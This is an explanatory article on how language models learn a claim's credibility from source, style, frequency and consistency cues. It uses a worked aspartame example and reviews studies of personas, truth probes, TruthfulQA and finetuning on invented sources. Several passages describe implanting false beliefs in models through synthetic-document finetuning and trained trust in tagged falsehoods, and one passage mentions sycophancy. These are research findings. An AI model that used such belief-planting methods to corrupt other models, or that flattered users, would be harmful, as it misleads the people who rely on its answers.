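# How language models learn which claims are credible from framing and status cues

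## What it means for a model to learn a claim's standing

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict how text continues. Much of that text makes claims, and it usually carries signs of how other people regard them. A health agency's report, a rant on a forum, a fact-check and a comic column can all contain the same sentence, and a practised reader gives it different weight in each. A claim's standing is how others regard it, whether as consensus, disputed, fringe, debunked or satirical. Standing differs from truth, since continental drift was a fringe idea for decades before geologists accepted it. A framing cue is text around a claim that signals its standing. A source cue is a framing cue that tells the reader who is speaking, such as an outlet's name, a web address or a job title. Researchers want to know whether language models pick up these cues, and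 whether the cues influence them more than argument quality does. Argument quality is how well the reasons and data given for a claim support it, regardless of who gives them.

### One claim in four framings

Take the claim that aspartame, the sweetener in many diet drinks, causes cancer. Four invented passages might contain it:

- A consensus report: "Having reviewed the human and animal studies, the committee concludes that aspartame causes cancer."
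- A fringe post: "Aspartame causes cancer and they have known for forty years. Copy this before it disappears."
- A debunking: "A message going round this week says that aspartame causes cancer. It is false."
- A satire: "Aspartame causes cancer, warns man lighting one cigarette from another."

All four examples contain the words "aspartame causes cancer", so a reader who kept only those words would learn the same thing from each. The facts about the sweetener are also the same, and the arguments hardly differ in quality, since even the committee mentions studies without reporting what they found. The examples differ in the speaker, the tone, and whether the speaker asserts the claim at all. The committee and the forum poster both assert it, but such speakers usually earn different amounts of trust. The fact-checker repeats it in order to deny it, and the satirist only pretends to assert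 it.

The international bodies that reviewed aspartame in 2023 did not go as far as the invented committee. IARC and JECFA's *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023) reports that IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, classed the sweetener as "possibly carcinogenic to humans" on limited evidence about one type of liver cancer. JECFA, a joint expert committee on food additives, kept the acceptable daily intake at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, which a 70-kilogram adult would exceed only by drinking more than 9 to 14 cans of diet soft drink a day. The findings are compatible because IARC grades the evidence that a substance can cause cancer at all, while JECFA estimates the risk at given doses. EFSA, the European Union's food safety authority, concluded in a July 2026 opinion that exposure to a salt combining aspartame with another sweetener stays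 below the acceptable intakes.

Campaigners disagree. The consumer group foodwatch (2025) had already written to the authority to say that independent studies suggesting harm kept accumulating, and according to RTL's *L'aspartame sans risque pour la santé ?* (2026), several organisations responded to the new opinion by demanding a precautionary ban. The claim's standing therefore depends on who is asked and on small differences in wording, such as the difference between "can cause cancer" and "causes cancer at the doses people drink".

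### How a model takes in text

Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. In this stage the developer feeds it a huge collection of text, much of it from the web, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next token, which is a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the word that actually came next more probable. Training of this kind lowers the sum, over the whole text, of

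$$-\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),$$

where $w_t$ is the word at position $t$. No term in the formula stands for truth. The formula does reward attention to context, since a pharmacology textbook and a forum post are likely to continue the same opening words differently.

Finetuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of texts, usually to change a behaviour or add a body of knowledge. Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to turn a text predictor into an assistant. It typically includes finetuning on example conversations, then reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to give answers that people or automatic graders score well. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. When a user pastes in an article, the model can use it for the rest of the conversation, which is called in-context use, but the article does not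 change the weights.

### Recognizing, using and internalizing

Studies of credibility often run three questions together.

1. Can a model recognize a claim's standing when someone asks? A researcher would show it the satire and ask whether the writer means it.
2. Does the model use standing when it reads? The researcher would leave the satire in the prompt, ask for advice on diet drinks, and see whether the joke leaks into the advice.
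3. Does standing change what the model internalizes, that is, what it comes through training to answer as if true when the training text is no longer present? The researcher would train it on thousands of such jokes and then ask about aspartame in a fresh conversation.

A model can recognize that a document is false and still come to believe its claims when trained on it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) used synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which further trains a model on many machine-written documents that treat a chosen claim as true. In one variant, every document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. When asked directly, the models easily spotted the notice and recognized the documents as false. Training on those documents still implanted the claims, and the notice weakened the beliefs only when the claims were egregious. Either the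 models did not use this ability during training, or using it did not stop them from learning the claims.

What a model recognizes about a claim's standing can also differ from what it uses when answering. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models pairs of real web passages on opposite sides of contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They measured how often a model's answer sided with each passage, its "win rate", and separately asked the models to rate how convincing each passage was from 1 to 5. The ratings barely correlated with the win rates. Those models are now old, and convincingness is not quite the same as standing, but the mismatch is a reason to distrust studies that only ask a model what sways it.

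A model can also read a claim without accepting it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) measured belief rate, the share of test answers in which a model treats a claim as true (studies score it differently). An unmodified model had a belief rate of 0.09 for false facts in its prompt. The experimenters then trained the model to accept whatever appeared inside a special tag. After training on 10,000 facts, its belief rate for tagged facts it had never seen before was 0.86. The tag is an artificial framing cue, and the result suggests that a model's response to a cue in its prompt depends heavily on earlier training.

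### What might move a model

Frequency in the training text seems to explain only part of why a model favors one side of a contested claim. On the simplest account, a model repeats whatever its training text said most often. A claim that appears a thousand times should then beat a rival that appears a hundred times, whatever text surrounds them, and debunking the aspartame claim would push a model towards it by repeating its words. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found part of this pattern in knowledge conflicts, where two texts, or a text and the model's memory, give incompatible answers. For example, a prompt might say that the capital of Poland is London. Models kept their memorized answer more often when the subject was more frequent. But the strength of this effect varied among the 31 models, and rephrasing the question or adding unrelated prose could change how far a model relied on memory,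 which frequency alone cannot explain.

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) offers an alternative to the frequency view. It contrasts the US Centers for Disease Control with the conspiracy site InfoWars on the safety of COVID vaccines, and proposes that a model infers from a text's features which persona produced it. A persona is a group of authors who share habits, including how reliable they are. On this account, the model learns which claims are credible from framing and source cues. A result that would favor this account over the frequency view is a model believing the aspartame claim more after training on the committee's version than on the forum's, when both versions are repeated equally often and give equal reasons.

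If learning depends instead on how well a claim fits the model's other knowledge, a claim that clashes with much of that knowledge should be hard to train into the model and an isolated claim should be easy, whatever the label. *Believe It or Not* hints that fit and framing interact, since the notice mattered only for the claims that were hardest to reconcile with the model's other knowledge.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) studied a narrow form of fit, how consistent falsehoods are with one another, while keeping true and false answers equally frequent. Each mathematics problem in the training text appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution, compared with the 50% expected from matching frequencies.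 When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, models of every size tested showed no preference for the correct solution (43.5 to 48.8%). The 59% is hard to explain by frequency or style, since both were the same for correct and wrong solutions. The finding has limits. Smaller models showed no preference even when the errors were random, models did prefer the truth to a false rule constructed differently, and two experiments designed to explain the effect by compression measured something else.

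The argument-quality account would gain support if a model's answers changed with the reasons and data in a text while names, tone, repetition and plausibility stayed fixed. On this account, a sound argument from an unknown forum should beat a weak one under an agency's letterhead. Wan and colleagues came close to this test when they edited their web passages. Adding scientific references or rewriting a passage in an objective tone had a neutral to negative effect on its win rate, while adding an opening sentence stating that the text was about the question raised the rate substantially. These results are hard to explain by either argument quality or credibility cues, and they point to relevance, which none of the four accounts mentions. They don't rule out the argument-quality account, because adding a reference signals evidence more than it supplies it.

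These factors are correlated in ordinary text. Official reports tend to be more formal, more widely quoted, more consistent with textbooks and better argued than forum posts, so a model that favors their claims may be responding to any or several of these four factors. Only experiments that vary one factor while holding the others constant can separate their effects.

### Three ways to measure belief

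Researchers infer a model's "belief" from its answers, the probabilities it gives to competing statements, or its internal activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes text.

Whether "belief" is the right word is open, and Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the dispute into a test of prediction. They put 16 different prompts to models about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting social-science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then fitted a single hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1 to each case, and assumed that the chance of a yes on decision $j$ depends on it as

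$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z),$$

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds, and $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ set the threshold and sharpness of that decision. For highly capable models, a $z$ inferred from some of the responses put the remaining ones in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models did much worse. A plain request for a probability turned out to be a fairly good measure of $z$, especially in the best models, which is reassuring for studies that rely on one.

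The answers users see depend on more than a model's beliefs. They also depend on the wording of the question, the required format, and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what a user says or seems to want. Models that give the same answer can also differ in how easily new evidence changes it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) compared models that had reached a prediction by reading a written-out record of observations with models that had read only a summary of the counts. A summary of 64 observations should weigh eight times as much against new evidence as a summary of 8, but in models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, each summary weighed as much as a few dozen written-out observations. So two models may both deny that aspartame causes cancer, but one may change its answer after reading the next contrary article.

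The probability method skips the answer. A researcher compares how probable the model finds "aspartame causes cancer" and "aspartame does not cause cancer" as continuations of the same text. Longer strings collect lower probabilities, so *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) averages over length:

$$\frac{\log P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid c)}{n},$$

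where $w_1,\dots,w_n$ are the $n$ tokens of a candidate reply, $c$ is the context, and $P$ is the probability the model gives to the whole reply in that context. The reply with the highest score counts as the model's choice.

Whether a model appears to prefer the truth depends on which falsehoods the truth is compared with. Suppose a model gives half its probability to the truth and spreads the other half evenly over $N$ different falsehoods. Each falsehood then gets $0.5/N$, so the truth is more probable than any one of them even though the model has no overall preference for truth over falsehood. In Krestnikov's experiment, the 86-million-parameter model favoured the correct solution in 87.4% of pairs with a single error, but its score was only 59.0% against every error the generator could have produced. More fundamentally, *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy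 Across Applied Domains* (2026) cautions that such a number is only the probability of some text in a context. After an opening in the style of a conspiracy forum, a high probability for the aspartame claim may just be an accurate prediction of what people on such forums write.

Researchers often read activations with a truth probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones by a model's internal activations. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, trained a similar classifier to recognize valid conclusions and compared it with the other two measures in a model of 0.6 billion parameters. The model judged whether conclusions followed from their premises in 1,200 cases, half of them valid. It answered yes every time, so its accuracy was 50%. Yet the margin between its scores for "yes" and "no" separated valid from invalid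 cases with an AUC of 0.887, and the probe reached 0.964. (AUC is the chance that a random valid case scores above a random invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Most of the disagreement came from a misplaced threshold, since "yes" outscored "no" even in the cases with the lowest margins. Moving the threshold by one fitted number raised accuracy to 81%. In a model of 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUC advantage over the margin shrank to 0.008.

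Logic puzzles are more clear-cut than disputes about sweeteners, and activations can also mislead. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge about a subject, so a falsehood that draws on familiar associations can produce internal states much like those for a fact. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B's activations just before the answer carried a good deal of information about the model's confidence, but distinguished right answers from wrong ones only a little better than chance (AUC 0.59). A probe that fires on the aspartame claim might only be detecting that the sentence was very common in the model's training data.

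Agreement between measures is stronger evidence than any single measure. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, the trained models answered as if the tagged falsehoods were true, and an internal readout of falsity was also near zero for those statements. The readout was higher when the same statements appeared in the prompt without the tag.

### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, for example about what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. A model does well on the test by avoiding false answers that are likely given its training text, which the paper calls imitative falsehoods.

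In 2021, the best model answered 58% of TruthfulQA's questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, as would be expected if they had learned the misconceptions more thoroughly. That trend has since reversed. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 update that introduced a two-choice version, reported that the most capable models now often scored highest and attributed a substantial part of this to post-training. In *ConflictScore* (2026), two small commercial models with access to retrieved documents scored between 84 and 89% on the two-choice version.

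Those scores need careful interpretation, because a model could get part of its score by learning how debunkings are worded. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that uses six surface features of an answer, such as its length, its hedging and above all its use of negation. Without the question, it separates true from false answers with 68.9% accuracy. Negation helps partly because the right reply to a question about a myth is often some form of "no".

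## Why predicting text rewards guessing who is reliable

Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next word, so a model will learn to track credibility only if doing so improves its predictions. Tracking credibility can help because some authors are more reliable than others, and each author's reliability tends to stay consistent within a text. For example, the claim that aspartame causes cancer is more likely to appear on a web page that has just called the moon landing a hoax than in a medical textbook. A model that can distinguish the two kinds of page will predict both better than a model that predicts the same mixture of claims everywhere.

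### The persona hypothesis

Joshi and colleagues proposed in 2023 that models do this by sorting authors into personas. They wanted to explain why classifiers could separate true from false statements by a model's activations, when nobody had told the model which statements were true. In their account, a persona $\lambda$ makes some authors more likely than others, and an author $\theta$, who has certain beliefs and a certain style, makes some texts $x$ more likely than others:

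$$\theta \sim p(\theta \mid \lambda), \qquad x \sim p(x \mid \theta).$$

No author is right about everything, so a model can form a general notion of reliability only by linking authors who are right about different subjects. Because it has only their texts, it must link them by features of those texts, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. Both features would group the BBC with the *New York Times*.

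The hypothesis is that a model infers a persona from the text before it and continues as that persona would, and that it can do this only if the reliable authors in its training text have features in common. An experimenter can test this by building a training set in which reliable authors share no features.

Joshi and colleagues count a text as truthful if it agrees with what most experts in the field accept, so their "truthful persona" reflects expert consensus as much as truth. They also allow for explicit framing cues. If a few claims in the training text come with verdicts from fact-checking sites, a model could use those verdicts to classify the claims that have none.

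Jacob Andreas had already argued in 2022 that a model can infer the beliefs and goals of a text's likely author. Researchers still build on both proposals. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), for example, starts from the conjecture that a probe aimed at an inferred persona will generalize better than one trained directly on a model's activations.

### Evidence from TruthfulQA

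If a model infers a persona before it answers, its activations should predict whether the answer will be truthful. Joshi and colleagues tested this with Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model from 2023. They recorded its activations as it processed each TruthfulQA question and used an automatic judge to label its answers. They then used a linear classifier to predict each label from the activations at the end of the prompt, before Alpaca had generated any of the answer. The classifier reached an F1 score of about 65% in the best layer (F1 combines the share of a classifier's detections that are correct with the share of cases it detects). It did no better than chance on activations from the instruction, which was the same for every question. Its predictions improved as more of the question was included, and adding the finished answer helped little.

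Something in the question evidently helps determine whether the answer will be truthful. Joshi and colleagues suggest that it is the question's style or a false presupposition, as in "Why does cracking your knuckles give you arthritis?" Topic might also explain the result, since Alpaca could know more about some subjects, so they tested the six largest question categories separately. The classifier beat guessing in five of them. A score of 65% is still a weak signal.

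They also finetuned Alpaca on 80% of the questions with truthful answers and tested it on the remaining 164. The facts in the two sets are unrelated, so learning that blood type has no influence on personality doesn't help with a question about weather and climate. Truthful answers still rose from 39% to 74%. Finetuning on false answers cut them to 10%.

| Alpaca finetuned on | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Another set of misconceptions, human judges |
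|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| Truthful answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO (search questions) | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

The last two rows are controls. Practice answering ordinary questions did not make the model more truthful, so the gain must come from something specific to the truthful answers. Finetuning on a fifth of the questions worked about as well as finetuning on four fifths, which fits the idea that finetuning selects a habit the model already has. Truthfulness also rose in entire categories of questions that the experimenters had left out of the finetuning.

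Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that Alpaca may simply have learned to contradict the question, since "no" is so often right in TruthfulQA. That habit would carry over to unrelated questions and to new categories. The separate set of misconceptions is somewhat less open to that shortcut, but the gain there was only five points, within the margin of error of about ten points on each figure. The fall after finetuning on false answers was much larger, so the evidence that a general habit carries over to other tests is stronger for untruthfulness than for truthfulness.

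### An arithmetic world with and without a reliable group

To test whether reliable authors must share features, Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers (the network design behind most current language models) on invented arithmetic. Each line of training text named an author and gave an equation with a made-up operator. Every operator had two meanings, one of which was randomly chosen to count as true. If an operator's true meaning was addition and its false meaning was subtraction, a reliable author would usually write 5 as the result for 3 and 2, while an unreliable author would usually write 1.

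In one version of this world, authors A and B gave the true result at least 80% of the time for every operator, while author C did so at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each of the three was reliable on two of the four operators, with little overlap. Four more authors, D to G, appeared in both versions but never with the fourth operator. The experimenters asked the model to complete equations that paired these authors with that operator.

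When the data included a group of reliable authors, the model predicted that author G, who had been right about the other three operators, would give the true result for the fourth. It predicted the false result for author D, who had been wrong about the other three. Without a reliable group, it predicted the false result even for G, because the author who most resembled G was wrong about the fourth operator. The model had seen true results for every operator in both cases, but without a reliable group it had no feature that connected the authors who gave them.

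Probes on the same kind of model showed that it computed both the true and the false answer, whoever the author was. One probe recovered the true result from the activations just before the answer with 92 to 100% accuracy, and another recovered the false result with 79 to 96%. Control probes for an unrelated operation stayed below 48%. The model seems to work out both results and then select one to suit the author. This could explain why a little finetuning changes so much, since it only has to change the selection. It would also mean that a model that answers truthfully still has the false answer available for texts where it fits.

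The experiment makes the task easier than it is in ordinary prose, because it labels every author and the reliable authors agree about nearly everything. A model trained on web text has to infer the author from the text.

### What one hidden bit is worth

Models could also use clues to reliability other than shared style. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simpler assumption, the truth co-occurrence hypothesis: true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that knows some facts could judge a page's reliability by checking its claims about those facts, even if the page has no distinctive style and names no source.

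They built a toy world to calculate how much this would help. Each training text contains two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". A hidden bit $T$ determines whether the text is reliable. With probability $\rho$, $T$ is 1 and both attributes are correct. Otherwise, $T$ is 0 and each attribute is a random draw from $N$ possible attributes.

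Suppose the model has memorized all the correct attributes and now has to predict the last one. The cost of a prediction, in bits, is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the model gave to what actually came next. A model that ignores $T$ does best by giving the correct attribute a probability of about $\rho$ and spreading the remaining $1-\rho$ evenly over the others. A model that tracks $T$ can give the correct attribute a probability of 1 in reliable texts, and in unreliable ones give every attribute $1/N$. When $N$ is large, the costs are:

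| Kind of text | How common | Cost if the model ignores $T$ | Cost if it tracks $T$ | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | $\rho$ | $\log_2 \frac{1}{\rho}$ | $0$ | $\log_2 \frac{1}{\rho}$ |
| Unreliable | $1-\rho$ | $\log_2 N + \log_2 \frac{1}{1-\rho}$ | $\log_2 N$ | $\log_2 \frac{1}{1-\rho}$ |

Weighting each saving by how common the text is gives the average saving, which is the binary entropy of $\rho$:

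$$H_2(\rho) = \rho \log_2 \frac{1}{\rho} + (1-\rho)\log_2\frac{1}{1-\rho}.$$

If half of all texts are reliable, tracking the reliability bit saves $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1$ bit per text. If 90% are reliable, it saves $0.9 \times 0.152 + 0.1 \times 3.32 \approx 0.47$ bits. If 99% are, it saves $0.99 \times 0.0145 + 0.01 \times 6.64 \approx 0.08$ bits. The saving shrinks as the share of reliable texts, $\rho$, rises from one half, and it reaches zero at $\rho = 1$.

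When most texts are reliable, most of the reduction in prediction loss comes from the unreliable ones. At $\rho = 0.9$ they account for about 70% of it, because the model assigns less probability to the correct attribute when the author is likely to get it wrong. This training rewards a model for identifying reliable authors, and equally for repeating the errors of unreliable ones. It does not train the model to prefer reliable authors when the model itself answers a question.

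$H_2(\rho)$ is also the most that a model could reduce its prediction loss by guessing whether the source is reliable. In the toy world, the first attribute reveals this almost completely, since an attribute drawn at random from many is very unlikely to be correct. On a real page, one true sentence is much weaker evidence that the next is true.

### Do false statements cluster in real text?

Ravfogel and colleagues found evidence that events labeled "certain-false" cluster within documents. They used a dataset of 2,913 documents in which events are labeled, and 2.1% of the events with a definite label were certain-false. If these were scattered at random, the probability that two events from the same document were both certain-false would be 0.00044. The observed figure was 0.0009, about twice as high.

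This check is weaker than it looks, because "certain-false" means that the text says an event didn't happen, not that the author said something false. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) created the labels for *MAVEN-FACT* by having annotators judge each event from the text alone. If a sentence accurately said that a storm never reached land, the landfall would therefore get this label. Ravfogel and colleagues also describe the documents as news articles, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) assembled them for *MAVEN* from the introductions of English Wikipedia articles about major events, a third of them military conflicts. The clustering shows that some encyclopedia articles, such as one about a cancelled concert tour, mention more things that didn't happen than others do. It isn't evidence that unreliable claims tend to appear together, though that is plausible.

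The clustering is also slight. After one certain-false event, the chance that another event in the document is certain-false rises from 2.1% to about 4.3%. On these figures, knowing one event's label would save roughly 0.0003 bits in predicting another's, out of a possible 0.15. A model would have to combine many such hints over a long document to gain much.

### Facts first, reliability later

The toy world shows that ordinary next-word training can produce a signal for reliability without stylistic cues. Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on it, with 99% of texts reliable. They learned in two phases. The network memorized the facts within the first 1,000 batches, and then predicted the correct attribute with near certainty in both reliable and unreliable texts. A linear classifier could not separate the two kinds of text by the network's activations until about 7,500 batches,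 or roughly a million examples, when it suddenly could. At about the same time, the network began to lower the probability of the correct attribute in unreliable texts.

The order makes sense, because a network can't detect that a statement is wrong until it has stored something to compare it with. The timing also fits the reward calculation. As the share of reliable texts rose, the signal took longer to appear. It emerged even at 99.9%, but not at 100%, where tracking the bit doesn't improve prediction. The same two phases appeared when the researchers trained small transformers on English sentences that paired true statements with true ones and false statements with false ones.

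Ravfogel and colleagues traced the mechanism in a simplified network with one layer. When the network is given "capital of France", it retrieves "Paris" from its weights. If the text continues with "Paris", the retrieved and observed attributes largely cancel, which leaves an activation vector with a smaller magnitude. If the text continues with "Rome", both attributes remain and the magnitude is larger. A normalization step then scales every vector to the same magnitude, which enlarges whatever is left in the smaller one, including the network's prediction about the second subject. A correct first statement therefore makes the next prediction more confident.

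Large models follow this pattern only loosely. Ravfogel and colleagues tested snapshots of Pythia-6.9B, published by the research group EleutherAI, from throughout the model's training. They measured how well each snapshot completed factual statements after true or false ones. At step 1,000 the model recalled under 1% of the facts and was equally uncertain after true and false statements. By step 3,000 it recalled 24% and was already more uncertain after false ones. Recall and this gap in uncertainty then rose together for most of training, with recall reaching 88% at the end. The researchers suggest that the phases overlapped heavily because a real model keeps encountering new facts while it learns to use the old ones. They found no sign in Pythia that normalization creates the signal, so the mechanism apparently doesn't carry over to a real model, although the broad prediction does.

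### False sentences earlier in a prompt

A model that has learned to track reliability should be less likely to state facts correctly after reading falsehoods. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this by having Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, complete sentences about the language a person speaks. The correct completion was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences of the same kind than after two true ones. They then took the difference between the model's average activations for true and for false statements and added it to the activations in one layer. This tended to make correct completions more probable, even after false sentences. The direction given by this difference evidently affects what the model writes, although researchers dispute what such directions represent.

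The test does not show that the model inferred an unreliable author. The model could have taken two wrong answers in a row as a sign that the exercise called for wrong answers, or it could have merely continued the pattern. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in a task that involves no claims about the world. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as words came in. Then they edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at the hundredth turn. The effect also appeared in models with more than 200 billion parameters.

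By contrast, Qwen3 reasoning models that wrote out their thinking before each answer stayed accurate even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning rewards getting the task right more than continuing the text plausibly, or because the models' earlier thinking was no longer in the context. If the first explanation is right, models learn to match the reliability of the surrounding text in pretraining, and later training can override that tendency. A result from a model without that later training, such as the factor of 4.55, may then be weak evidence of how a current assistant behaves.

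### Random errors and consistent errors

In all these experiments, an author's name or an earlier statement hints at what is coming. Krestnikov removed such hints to test whether a model would still lean towards correct solutions. Each of his mathematics problems comes with both a correct and a wrong solution in the same format, so the text before the solution doesn't reveal which of them will follow.

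When the errors are random, the model with 86 million parameters modestly favors the correct solution, giving it 59.0% of the probability, where 50% would mean no preference. The share was 59.4% with a second training set made by a different generator. When all the errors follow one false rule, such as expanding $a(b+c)$ as $ab+c$, the advantage disappears in the main experiments. The correct solution's share even fell slightly below 50%, but mostly because the false solutions were a little shorter, which raises their probability. With solutions of equal length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%.

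Frequency matters a great deal when the errors are consistent. When solutions by the false rule made up 60% of the training text, a small model favoured them in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% of the text it favoured them in 90%. Random errors must be far more common before a model favours them. With four random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct one a probability of 36%, compared with the 20% that would match its frequency. Krestnikov also tested altered Wikipedia paragraphs, for instance with every "France" changed to "Japan". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text showed no preference for the originals.

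The first version of the paper made larger claims, which Krestnikov has since withdrawn, mainly because they relied on pairwise scoring. This method compares the correct solution with one wrong solution at a time, so it overstates how strongly the model favors the correct solution when many wrong solutions share the remaining probability.

Krestnikov showed how large the flaw is by training models on several false rules at once, with a rule picked at random for each problem. Going from one false rule to two raised the pairwise score from 47% to 79%, which had looked like strong evidence that models reject inconsistent falsehoods. But the correct solution's share of the total probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. With ten rules, the pairwise score reached 90%, while the share fell to 39%.

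Krestnikov had also argued that the longer a false system's shortest description is, the more models penalize it. To test this, he varied the number of constants a false rule had to store from 1 to 64. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share fell from 55.6% with the simplest false rule to 51.3% with the most complicated, so making the false rule more complex did not increase the preference for the truth. The 55.6% result is also the exception to the finding on consistent errors, because the simplest rule was perfectly consistent and the correct solution still had the larger share. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception.

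Another control avoids the scoring flaw by keeping the same list of about 17 possible wrong answers for each problem and changing only how the one printed in the training text is chosen. In one condition the choice is random. In another, it depends on a single visible digit of the problem, a rule that a model can learn. The other conditions use the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, or the sum of all the numbers in the problem, which no model learned.

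| How the training text picks its wrong answer | Correct answer's share of probability |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By the sum of all the numbers (never learned) | 53.2–56.1% |
| By the sum of two or three digits | 47.6–49.2% |
| By one digit | 43.1–44.7% |
| One false rule for every problem (scored against its single wrong answer) | 49.3–50.7% |

The models in this control had between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, though not every condition covers the whole range. The correct answer lost its advantage as the wrong answer became easier to predict from the question. However, the figures for one digit do not show that models prefer such falsehoods. In a model with 474 million parameters, the correct answer still had 65% of the probability shared between it and the wrong answer that the text would have printed. Its low share of the total probability may just mean that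 the model was less sure of its arithmetic. The training sets also did not contain the same problems.

If the finding holds for ordinary claims, a model would favor the truth over unrelated errors without any help from framing, but not over an organized false doctrine. Homeopathy, for example, has principles from which an adherent can derive a remedy for any complaint, so its answers are as predictable from the question as a pharmacologist's. A model would need something else to tell the two apart, such as a conflict with facts it knows or cues about who is speaking. Krestnikov found a hint that conflicts help. The truth did better when he added steps that checked the false results against other calculations, but he measured this only with the pairwise score.

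### What "truth" means in a toy world

In all of these training sets, a model can learn what is true only from what the text repeats or what is consistent. Joshi and colleagues chose the true meaning of each arithmetic operator at random, so a model could identify that meaning only from what appeared alongside it. Ravfogel and colleagues say that the true attribute in their world is the one that appears most often with a subject. Krestnikov's correct solutions are objectively correct, but the models showed no general preference for them over a consistent false rule.

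Such models therefore learn something closer to how widely accepted a claim is than to whether it is true. A model trained on the geology of the 1920s would have learned the majority view that continents don't move, and would have associated a page defending continental drift with unreliable authors. According to the co-occurrence hypothesis, it would then have predicted further errors on that page.

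Toy worlds can show that a certain kind of data is enough to produce a behaviour, and they can rule out explanations by leaving things out. The texts of Ravfogel and colleagues have no style, so style cannot be necessary for a model to track reliability. But toy worlds do not show how strong these effects are in real text, where style, source, topic and frequency vary together. They also simplify falsehood. Ravfogel and colleagues fill the unreliable texts with random attributes and concede that real false claims follow patterns. A popular myth is the same wrong answer repeated thousands of times, which makes it more like Krestnikov's consistent errors than his random ones. In such cases, with no cues in the text, his models favoured the more frequent answer. Training experiments are needed to test whether style and source would change that in ordinary prose. They are also needed to test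 the consistency hypothesis, which holds that a model comes to favour a style if texts in that style agree with most others.

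## Training experiments on source and style

If models learn credibility from their training text, a source that has agreed with other text should influence a model more than one that hasn't, even on new claims the model can't check. Researchers have tested this by finetuning models on invented facts, which lets them control what each source says and how often other text supports it. Others have put source labels in front of ordinary web pages during pretraining to see whether models learn more from the same amount of text.

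### Random tags as sources

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) tested source cues that had no prior meaning. Each source was a tag of six random characters, and each of its statements was a definition pairing a random alias with a famous person. For example, "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" means that, according to the source "qwerty", xyz is Cleopatra. They finetuned Pythia 2.8B on facts about 4,000 people. Six questions about each person covered gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality, and most of the questions used an alias instead of the person's name.

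| Stage | Tag | People | Example of a definition | Questions and answers in the training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable | 1,000 | xyz is Cleopatra | Fit the definition (xyz was a queen) |
| 1 | Unreliable | 1,000 | abc is Socrates | Contradict it (abc lived in the UK) |
| 2 | Reliable | 320 | bgn is Darwin | None |
| 2 | Unreliable | 320 | qwe is Curie | None |
| 2 | New | 320 | Another alias and person | None |

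In stage 1, the model could learn which tag to believe by comparing the definitions with the answers. In stage 2, it read only definitions of new aliases, so the tag was the only hint about whether a definition was reliable. The researchers then asked questions about the new aliases and counted an answer as correct if it was true of the person in the definition, whichever tag the definition carried. The score therefore measured how far the model had internalized each definition.

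The model was better at answering questions about people whose definitions carried the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the difference as small but significant. They averaged over 20 runs, each with new tags, new aliases and a new division of people into groups, and the 95% confidence intervals were narrow. They call the effect implicit meta-learning because ordinary training changed how the model learned from later text, without any algorithm designed for that purpose.

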